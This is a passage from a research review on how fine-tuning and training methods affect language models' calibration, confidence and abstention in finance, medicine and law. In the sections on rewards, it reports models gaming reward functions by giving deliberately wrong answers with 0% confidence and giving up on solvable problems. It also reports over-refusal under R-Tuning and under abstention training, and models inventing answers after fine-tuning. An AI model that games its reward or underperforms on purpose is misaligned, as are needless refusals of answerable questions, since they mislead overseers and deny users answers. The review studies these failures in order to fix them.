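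A model that explains its refusal poorly did not necessarily refuse at random. Some of the revised questions seem to have a clear answer even without the missing premise. One asks at what level a partnership's income must be taxed for the partnership to count as a pass-through. The expected answer, the individual partner, is part of the definition. When "none of the above" replaces that answer, a model only needs to know the tax rule to choose "none of the above" correctly.

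These models' stated confidence was often too high. XuanYuan3 averaged 87.9% confidence on the Chinese questions but answered 61.7% correctly, so its expected calibration error was at least 0.26. Fin-R1's was at least 0.13 in Chinese and 0.09 in English. DianJin-R1's average confidence in Chinese almost exactly matched its accuracy (77.8% and 77.7%), but it named the missing premise only 5.7% of the time. Confidence that matches accuracy may not reflect an understanding of why the answers are right.

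### Confidence in financial research

The most direct evidence on calibration in finance comes from ICBCBench, a test of research assistants mentioned earlier for its method of scoring citations. Li and colleagues asked 19 systems 80 questions with answers that a judge could verify, half in English and half in Chinese. Most questions required combining several sources, and the systems gave a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer.

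Li and colleagues sorted each system's answers by confidence into eight bins of ten and calculated the root-mean-square calibration error:

$$\text{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|S_k|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(S_k) - \text{conf}(S_k)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $S_k$ is the set of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the number of answers. Because this measure squares the gaps, it gives more weight to large gaps than the ordinary expected calibration error does. For the same bins, it is never smaller than that error.

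The errors ranged from 39% to 88%. A simple comparison shows how large these are. If a system with accuracy $a$ claimed 100% confidence in every answer, its error in bins of ten would be roughly

$$\sqrt{(1-a)^2 + \frac{a(1-a)}{10}}$$

where the second term allows for chance differences between the bins. The last column of the table applies this formula to seven of the systems.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
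|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 46% | 44% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 51.3% | 51% | 51% |
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 35.0% | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 52% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.5% | 39% | 79% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 22.5% | 56% | 79% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.8% | 88% | 96% |

OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a model search and use other tools, was the most accurate with GPT-5.5, but its stated confidence was no better calibrated than if it had claimed certainty on every answer. If it had stated 59% confidence each time, its calibration error would have been about 16%. Li and colleagues consider a system well calibrated if its calibration error is below 60% and its accuracy is above 30%, which is far too lenient a standard for financial decisions.

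Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest calibration error, although it got only 18 of the 80 questions right. Its average confidence can't have exceeded 62%, so it must have expressed doubt about many of its answers. A user would get few right answers from it but more warning that an answer might be wrong. The study reports no measure of discrimination, so it is unknown whether the model was less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

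With the tools in OpenClaw, GPT-5.5's accuracy more than doubled, but its calibration error fell by only six percentage points. If its confidence had stayed the same, the error should have fallen much further, so its confidence probably rose nearly as much as its accuracy. Perhaps finding sources raised its confidence even when those sources were inconclusive.

Only three of the 19 systems have published citation scores. In reports written in English, sources supported 74% of the cited statements from OpenAI's assistant, 57% from Google's and 46% from Jina's. For reports in Chinese, the figures were 79%, 73% and 38%. The other 16 systems' totals match what they would get with zero for both citations and source quality, so they can't be fairly compared with the totals of the three systems that received marks for both.

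### Confidence in forecasts

Forecasts test confidence more strictly, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that happened after its training. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes its questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcome of future events. Nel gave five models 300 questions whose outcomes were settled in October and November 2025. The models had to answer yes or no and state their confidence that the answer was "yes".

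Only eight of the questions were in the exchange's financial category and four in economics, while 83 were about sport. Claude Opus 4.5 got six of the eight financial questions right, but eight questions are too few to estimate its accuracy, let alone its calibration.

Nel reports that all five models were overconfident and that GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length, was by far the worst calibrated. The general overconfidence is credible, but the ranking is doubtful. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence below 50% only once, which should mean that it rated "yes" as the more likely answer almost every time. Yet its published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it answered "no" to about 230 of the 300 questions. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose, rather than in "yes".

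If so, the scoring would treat "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% probability of "yes", and would count a correct forecast as a serious error. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 suggest that they often did the same. Nel also reports an average confidence that mostly avoids the problem, because it counts a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". The last column below is that average minus each model's accuracy.

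| Model | Accuracy | Published ECE | Average confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 73.7% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 79.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 80.1% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 81.7% | 16.0 points |

On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 is still the least overconfident, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out from the others. These data therefore give little support to Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration. When the models stated more than 90% confidence in their forecasts, between 15% and 32% of those forecasts were wrong.

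## Does fine-tuning for a field make a model's confidence better or worse?

Fine-tuning can make a model's calibration better or worse, and much depends on what the training examples teach. In law, Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on labelled questions, which made it much better calibrated. In medicine, Testoni and Calixto tested two specialist models, and one was better calibrated than a similar general model while the other was worse. Several of the finance models that RealFin tested were overconfident, but the study did not test the models they were fine-tuned from.

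If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The effect of fine-tuning is then

$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\text{average confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy}$$

so calibration gets worse when training raises confidence more than accuracy.

### Why familiar examples make a model overconfident

According to *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning raises a model's confidence without raising its accuracy much when the training examples repeat what the model already knows. Many examples in a specialist training set do this, because a general model has already been trained on a great deal of text about medicine or law. Training usually minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. This loss falls from 0.105 at 90% to 0.010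 at 99%, so training pushes the probability up even when the model already picks the right answer. With a new fact, the model first has to learn the answer, and its accuracy and confidence rise together.

Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B the questions in OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and sorted them into known questions, which the model could already answer, and new ones, which it couldn't. They built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all new questions to all known ones, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. The ECE rose with the share of known questions, both on OpenBookQA and on two other question sets. Replacing a fifth of the new questions with known ones was enough to worsen calibration.

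When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. Its average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for the copy trained on new questions. The effect on calibration also appeared in three other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and on a version of the medical examination set MedMCQA without answer options.

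Ordinary training sets mix known and new questions. The table shows how Llama 3 8B performed after standard fine-tuning on five such sets. The fourth column shows what its ECE would have been if its confidence had been 100% for every answer. The last column shows the result of CogCalib, a training method that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always claimed 100% | ECE with CogCalib |
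|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.152 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.4% | 0.165 | 0.186 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande, small | 78.0% | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.089 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 0.095 | 0.099 | 0.020 |

On four of the five sets, the fine-tuned model was almost as badly calibrated as if it had claimed certainty every time. The results table has no row for the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of this error the training caused. The experiment with six training sets also compares fine-tuned copies only with one another. There is therefore strong evidence that training on known examples is worse for calibration than training on new ones, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning on a typical mixture leaves a model worse calibrated than before.

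CogCalib penalises high confidence only on examples to which the model already gives a high probability. The version in the table cut ECE by more than half on every set without lowering accuracy. Applying the penalty to all examples, or to a random selection, lowered accuracy. This supports the idea that known and new examples affect the model differently.

Deleting the known examples improved calibration less reliably. Removing a quarter of them improved it on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Deletion also shrinks the training set, which the main experiment avoided. A hospital therefore can't rely on removing familiar material from its training data to improve calibration.

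### How the type of training changes confidence

The training method matters as well as the examples. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first, trained with supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to build a specialist model, learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The second, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right. The third, trained with on-policy distillation, also wrote its own solutions, but learned to match the probabilities that the larger model gave to each token.

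The researchers measured internal confidence from token probabilities. They tested whether confidence before the reasoning began predicted which problems the model would solve. After the reasoning, they compared a majority vote among all the model's attempts with a vote among the most confident tenth. The table gives averages over four sets of problems.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
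|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the least useful confidence before reasoning and the most useful afterwards. The AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning means the model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. However, this measure uses only the reply's first-token probabilities, so it may partly reflect how the model usually begins a solution.

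After supervised fine-tuning, confidence was most useful during the reasoning. Stopping low-confidence attempts raised accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition from 19% to 27%. After distillation, confidence became higher in wrong attempts than in right ones towards the end. Discarding nine tenths of the votes can itself make a majority vote less accurate, so the lower scores in the last column do not prove that confidence was useless for these two models.

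A developer who has validated a confidence measure should therefore test it again after any further training. The study covers only mathematics and one small model, and two of its four problem sets have only 30 problems each. It also measures how well confidence ranks problems and attempts, not whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, so it can't show which method gives the lowest ECE.

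Training can also change how confident a model sounds without changing its internal confidence to match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on long reasoning texts made models' language more hesitant and self-questioning, but that this language did not correspond to lower internal confidence. A doctor or lawyer therefore cannot infer from a hesitant tone that a model has low confidence in its answer. *AbstentionBench* found that reasoning training can also make models abstain less.

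### New facts can erase abstention

Wang and colleagues used only questions that had right answers, so their results, which might favor training a model mainly on new knowledge, do not show what happens when the model should decline. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this and found that learning new facts can make a model stop declining questions it cannot answer.

One study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on facts the models could not have known, either invented or from news published in the first half of 2025, then asked them about other things they could not know. One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but Llama 3 had finished training before then, and the original model correctly replied that it had no information. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

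Human readers judged whether the models' replies to a set of unanswerable questions admitted ignorance. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on any of three sets of new facts, neither model admitted ignorance on any question. With LoRA, a method that uses less computing power and trains only a small number of added weights, the models continued to admit ignorance on at most 15% of the questions.

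SEAT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, preserved it on 95–100%. It changes the training in two ways:

- It freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the model's parameters, which limits how far the model can drift.
- It replaces the name of the subject in each training example with an invented one, and penalises the model if its response to the altered example differs from the original model's.

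The quantity that training minimises becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new facts}} + \gamma\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned}})$$

where the KL term measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's on the altered examples, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 1,000 patients. The penalty discourages the model from inventing similar details about a patient whose record it has never seen.

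Both changes contributed. After training on one of the invented sets, Llama 3 still abstained on 81% of the questions with parameter freezing alone, 63% with the penalty alone and 95% with both. Models trained with SEAT also learned almost all the new facts and still answered 99% of ordinary factual questions correctly, so they were not refusing everything.

The total loss of abstention may be an extreme case. Shen and colleagues trained the models until they could recite nearly every new fact, and ordinary fine-tuning gave them no examples of declining. FinRAG-12B's training included unanswerable questions, and it declined more often than the model it came from. The SEAT experiments also did not measure confidence. They show that a model could become better calibrated on answerable questions and still start inventing answers to unanswerable ones.

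### Medical models compared with general ones

Three studies compare the calibration of medical and general models. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on questions about medical images. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked medical and general models whether medical statements were true.

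Within each study, the models compared in the table received the same questions and prompts. The other conditions were less equal.

| General model | Medical model | Same base | Same size | Accuracy (general, medical) | Better calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | Yes | Yes | 76%, 74% (definitions); 59%, 53% (jargon) | General |
| Molmo-7B | LLaVA-Med-7B | No | Yes | Not reported | General |
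| Small open models | Meditron-7B, Me-LLaMA-13B | No | No | 59–71%, 82–83% | Medical |

Keng and Sun compared UltraMedical with another model on two tasks based on patients' notes, and UltraMedical was more overconfident on both. One task was to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The other was to decide whether a term was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The paper plots both models' calibration, but its text gives no ECE values, so the size of the difference is unclear.

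One published figure gives an idea of the size. On the jargon task, Keng and Sun report the average gap between the scores (logits) of the two options when one model was wrong and the other right. This gap $m$ corresponds to a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The average gap was 3.04 for UltraMedical's errors and 1.64 for the general model's, which correspond to confidences of about 95% and 84%.

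The jargon labels are questionable, however. Experts had marked all the terms as words that people with little schooling might not understand. Based on an automated comparison with Wiktionary, Keng and Sun then reclassified some of them, such as "vaccination" and "addiction", as ordinary words. UltraMedical made 368 errors on terms that the general model got right. In 367 of these, it called a supposedly ordinary word jargon, and some of those answers are defensible.

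The definitions task is better evidence. The models' accuracy differed by only two percentage points, which could be chance, so lower accuracy can explain little of UltraMedical's greater overconfidence. The study is therefore good evidence that UltraMedical is more overconfident than the general model, but it does not show that the medical content of its training was responsible, because other aspects of the training could have had the same effect. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version, but the results were not good enough to use.

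On the definitions task, the four internal parts that contributed most to the answers were the same in UltraMedical and the original model. On the jargon task, UltraMedical relied more than the original did on parts that favoured the answer "jargon". Fine-tuning thus seems to have strengthened existing tendencies more than it reorganised the model's knowledge. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, but nobody checked how much of UltraMedical's training material the original model had already learned.

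Comparisons of two other pairs of related models gave opposite results. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared Gemma 3 27B with MedGemma 27B, its medical version. Their accuracy was similar, but the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was 0.277 for Gemma and 0.707 for MedGemma. A single bin with few answers can produce a gap that large, so this is weaker evidence than a difference in ECE.

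*BioMistral* (2024), by contrast, reports that its medical model was better calibrated than its parent, Mistral 7B Instruct, in six of seven sets of results. The ECE averaged about 0.15 for BioMistral and 0.17 for its parent. BioMistral's developers continued pretraining the parent model on medical research articles, which may affect confidence differently from training on questions and answers.

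Comparing a fine-tuned model with a general model from the same family can mislead if the two come from different versions. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out that BioMistral was built from version 0.1 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model. Version 0.3, released less than a year later, had different general training, so comparing BioMistral with it would not isolate the effect of training on medical articles.

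Du and colleagues asked medical and general models to state their confidence in their answers to 1,179 questions about medical images. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.443 for LLaVA-Med, a medical model, and 0.277 for Molmo, a general one. They suggest that fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration, but MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained with reinforcement learning, had the lowest ECE, at 0.256.

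The gap also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked for several guesses with a probability for each, the ECE was 0.427 for LLaVA-Med and 0.397 for Molmo. The gap could also partly reflect differences in accuracy. For example, if two models always stated 95% confidence, but one was right 51% of the time and the other 67%, their ECEs would be 0.44 and 0.28.

The four models' stated confidence was little help in finding errors, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models on medical images and found that all were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.20 to 0.34. Since general models are also poorly calibrated, the results for LLaVA-Med show that one medical model was badly calibrated, but not that medical fine-tuning was the cause.

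**Meditron and Me-LLaMA.** The study of medical statements found the opposite, that the medical models were better calibrated. It presents calibration curves instead of ECE values. At confidence levels above 50%, Me-LLaMA's confidence was fairly close to its accuracy, while Meditron was overconfident between 40% and 80%.

Three quarters of the statements were false, so a system that always answered "false" would have been right 75% of the time. The small general models averaged 59–71%, depending on the family, while the two medical models scored 82% and 83%. The general models' poor calibration may just reflect their low accuracy. The result supports choosing these medical models over those general ones for this task, but it is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

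In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), most of the small classifiers trained for the task had an expected calibration error of about 0.03, compared with 0.085 to 0.185 for three large general models. The classifiers could only label a report as consistent or inconsistent, so their good calibration may not carry over to models that write answers.

### What a sound test needs

A convincing test would measure a general model's calibration before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompts and the same way of obtaining confidence. Developers often omit one of the two measurements. *Aletheia* (2026), for example, reports an ECE of 0.275 for a diagnostic model after fine-tuning but not before. It compares the two versions only on accuracy and the wording of their answers, so readers can't tell whether fine-tuning improved calibration.

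The researchers should also train another copy in the same way on material from outside the field. If both copies become overconfident, the medical or legal content is probably not the cause. Training each copy several times would show how much the results vary by chance. Sorting the training examples into known and new ones beforehand would test Wang and colleagues' explanation.

All the copies should then answer three groups of questions:

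- **Questions from the field**, such as the medical specialties in which a hospital will use the model.
- **Questions from outside the field**, because users will ask them and confidence may not transfer.
- **Unanswerable questions**, each paired with an answerable version, to measure both failed and false abstention.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that much of this is practical. It measured GPT-4.1 mini before and after fine-tuning, inside and outside the training fields, and checked that accuracy had barely changed. However, the fine-tuning aimed to improve the model's confidence estimates, not its knowledge of a field.

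Any recalibration should also be tested on the questions from outside the field. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MedMCQA, its ECE on law questions was 0.226. Recalibrating the model on medical questions raised this error to 0.342. The change of format may have contributed, since only the law questions had answer options.

For each group of answerable questions, the test should report accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC. Accuracy and average confidence show whether ECE changed because the model became less accurate or more confident. AUROC shows whether recalibration could fix the model's confidence. In the study by Byun and colleagues, a simple correction cut the average ECE of stated confidence on questions with fixed options from 0.243 to 0.038 but left the AUROC unchanged.

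## Can a model be trained to abstain and to state honest confidence?

Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's confidence as a side effect, but developers can also train a model directly to abstain or to state its confidence accurately. This usually works on questions like those in the training set, and part of the improvement carries over to medicine and law. But a badly chosen target or reward can make a model refuse far too often or teach it to give wrong answers.

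### Training on "I don't know"

The simplest recipe is supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a widely used version, which *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes in two steps:

1. The developer asks the model questions with known answers and records which ones it gets wrong.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on these questions, with "I don't know" as the target for those it got wrong.

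The weakness of this recipe is that the labels describe the model before training, and fine-tuning changes what it can answer. If the model becomes able to answer a question labelled "I don't know", that example teaches it to withhold knowledge. A label based on one attempt also depends partly on luck, because a question the model gets right half the time could receive either label. The developer must also choose the mix of examples. For FinRAG-12B, this meant trying different proportions of unanswerable questions.

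The R-Tuning paper reports that the ability to refuse carried over to other question sets. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) reports a much worse result from training Llama 3 8B with R-Tuning on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank factual questions. The table shows the share of all questions the model answered correctly.

| Question set | Before training | After R-Tuning | After An and Xu's method |
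|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (used for training) | 48.8% | 40.5% | 59.4% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |

On TriviaQA, the published scores imply that the R-Tuned model declined at least half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. An and Xu's own method uses reinforcement learning, sampling ten answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. It rewards the model for saying "sure" if its answer belongs to a group of at least five and "unsure" otherwise, and it separately rewards correct answers. This method lost fewer correct answers than R-Tuning, perhaps because the groups come from the model's current answers and change as it learns.

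### Rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

In reinforcement learning, the developer scores replies that the model writes itself. Suppose a right answer earns $r$, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $w$, and the model has a chance $q$ of being right. Answering has the higher expected reward when $qr + (1-q)w > a$, which means

$$q > \frac{a-w}{r-w}$$

The rewards therefore set a threshold, whether or not the developer intends one. The table shows the best strategy for three invented questions that a model has a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of getting right.

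| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Answer all three |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | Answer the first two |
| 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 95% | Refuse all three |

In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with R-Tuning and two of these schemes. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to answer from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The table gives results for Llama on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The coverage figures are calculated from the published scores.

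| Training | Coverage | Selective error rate | Right minus wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (told to abstain if unsure) | 64% | 57% | −9.1 |
| R-Tuning | 36% | 39% | 8.3 |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 | 99.9% | 51% | −1.0 |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 53% | 37% | 14.3 |
| CalibraRL | 39% | 31% | 14.4 |

When wrong answers cost nothing, the model answered almost everything, as the threshold predicts.

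CalibraRL changes the rewards from question to question. An answer earns 1 or −1, minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the model's confidence (its average token probability) and the outcome. An abstention earns

$$0.5\,(2s - 1)$$

where $s$ is the estimated probability that the model would get this question right less than half the time. Suppose eight replies to a question include two abstentions, one right answer and five wrong ones. Then $s$ is about 0.94, and each abstention earns 0.44. With five right answers and one wrong one, each abstention would lose 0.44. The developer needs an answer key but no fixed list of what the model knows, which avoids R-Tuning's problem with outdated labels. Starting from an R-Tuned model gave worse results than starting from the original.

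CalibraRL had the lowest selective error rate in all six combinations of model and question set, partly because it often answered fewer questions than the model trained with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The two methods had about the same average score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones, for Llama (21.8 and 21.9), but CalibraRL scored higher for Qwen (20.9 to 15.4). Results on new question sets varied. After training on TriviaQA, Llama scored 9.7 on Natural Questions but −1.4 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents.

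CalibraRL also reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by 30.8% on average, but this doesn't show that the models became less confident. For Llama on Natural Questions, the ECE fell from 0.318 to 0.193 while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 43% to 69%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence would have risen from about 75% to 88%, and the improvement in ECE would have come from skipping hard questions.

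Terven and colleagues found less benefit from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B twelve times on TriviaQA questions with the payoff rule described earlier, in which declining every question scores zero. Before training, the model scored −0.141 when told the threshold. After training, it abstained more, but three of the four versions of the training averaged below zero, the lowest at −0.027, and the fourth averaged only 0.009. The original model scored 0.024 when a recalibrated confidence score was used to choose which of its answers to release.

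One possible reason is that this kind of training depends on differences in reward between replies to the same question. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers the reward for a right answer from 0.35 to 0.15 and the reward for a wrong one from −0.65 to −0.85. The difference between the two rewards is 1 in both cases, so the higher threshold has no effect unless some of the sampled replies abstain.

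Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy to judge its answers. Compared with the recalibrated score, the judge raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the selective error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%. However, it still scored slightly below zero on Natural Questions, so a developer would have to test such a judge on the kinds of questions it will be used for.

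### Teaching a model to recognise unanswerable questions

A model may also need to decline because the question itself lacks an answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to say "I don't know" to such questions and explain what was missing. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a set in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. The main rewards were:

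| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

The higher the penalty for false abstention, the more likely it must be that a question is unanswerable before the model should abstain. Suppose the model would get an answerable question right half the time and could always explain what an unanswerable one lacks. It should then abstain when the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds one third if there is no penalty, or 60% if the penalty is 1. Liang and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions, mostly from the same sources as the worked examples.

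| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | False abstention | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained with no penalty for false abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
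| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The model refused almost no questions when its training included no unanswerable ones, but without the penalty it refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

Most of the rise from 9.4% to 68.1% was possible without the training, since five examples in the prompt were enough to get the model to decline 59.2% of unanswerable questions. Compared with that prompt, the full training raised that share by another 9 percentage points and accuracy by 7, and lowered false abstention by 3. Gains were also smaller on two question sets that Liang and colleagues had not used in training. The model went from declining 30.0% of unanswerable questions to 40.1% on one set, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other.

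These rewards favor guessing over abstaining when a question is answerable but the model doesn't know the answer. A wrong answer scores 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so guessing scores higher even when the model is almost certain to be wrong. A medical developer could use this training to make a model detect a missing weight or test result, but would need a different reward for gaps in the model's knowledge.

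### Why squared error rewards honest confidence

Another approach asks the model for a percentage with each answer and rewards it for accuracy and for honest confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward of this type, based on the squared error used in the Brier score. If the model's true chance of being right is $q$ and it states $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

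Stating a different $p$ changes only the first term, which is smallest when $p = q$. Suppose the true chance $q$ is 60%. The average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$. At $q = 0.6$ this falls steadily as $p$ rises, so the best strategy would be to claim certainty.

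Squared error alone has a serious flaw. An honest model still pays $q(1-q)$, which is zero when it is certain to be wrong. It can therefore get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds 1 point for a right answer, which makes the expected reward of an honest model

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

This increases with $q$, so the model does best by answering as well as it can and then stating its true chance.

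The weights matter. If the squared error counts twice, the expected reward is $q - 2q(1-q) = q(2q-1)$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below 50%. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so the best strategy on such a question is to give a wrong answer deliberately and state 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit such rewards. They trained three small open models on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied documents. In one set of document questions, they removed two documents at random, which left some questions without the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B.

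| Reward | BigMath, easy | DeepMath, easy | Documents removed, easy | Documents removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 95.4% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers minus squared error | 95.3% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the squared error | 95.3% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard document questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones, so the model tended to give up where it was least likely to succeed. On DeepMath, it stopped solving problems altogether, although it had been able to solve about half of them. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would be reasonable only for questions it could not answer.

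A model can get a perfect calibration score without answering anything correctly. In a simple task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with a logarithmic penalty got every answer wrong and gave each one 0% confidence, so its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00. The squared-error version had an ECE of 0.02 and an accuracy of 34.4%. Anyone who trains a model for calibration should therefore report its accuracy as well.

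Tan and colleagues found that models trained only for right answers were the most overconfident of those they compared, while a reward with a single squared-error term produced good calibration on BigMath. They also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, which might be better suited to questions about drug doses. The most cautious of these rewards cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%, so it would need testing before such use.

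Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalize wrong answers by $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence required to answer. The squared-error reward equals a model's average score under this penalty if $t$ varies at random, with low values more likely, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$. Training with squared error thus prepares a model for many thresholds, not just the one set by rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

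### Can a model learn from its own certainty?

Expert answers are expensive, so some developers train a model without an answer key by rewarding it for being certain. This can raise confidence without making the answers more accurate. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, combined such a reward with 100 verified examples of reasoning. Their method gives less weight to the model's certainty, and more to the verified examples, when the reasoning steps do little to make the final answer more probable.

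The training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 55.6% to 73.2% on CyberMetric, a set of 500 cybersecurity questions. The model's confidence, which Ma and colleagues calculated from token probabilities, was also more useful for picking out reliable answers. A measure of errors among the most confident 5% of answers was 6.8, compared with 28.3 after training on certainty alone. But 4 of the model's 25 most confident answers were wrong, which is too many for decisions that nobody checks.

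The method was also more accurate than the alternatives on two sets of finance questions, with accuracy rising from 19.5% to 47.1% on one and from 9.2% to 38.3% on the other. The published finance results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether confidence improved. The study did not test medicine or law.

### Does confidence training carry over to medicine and law?

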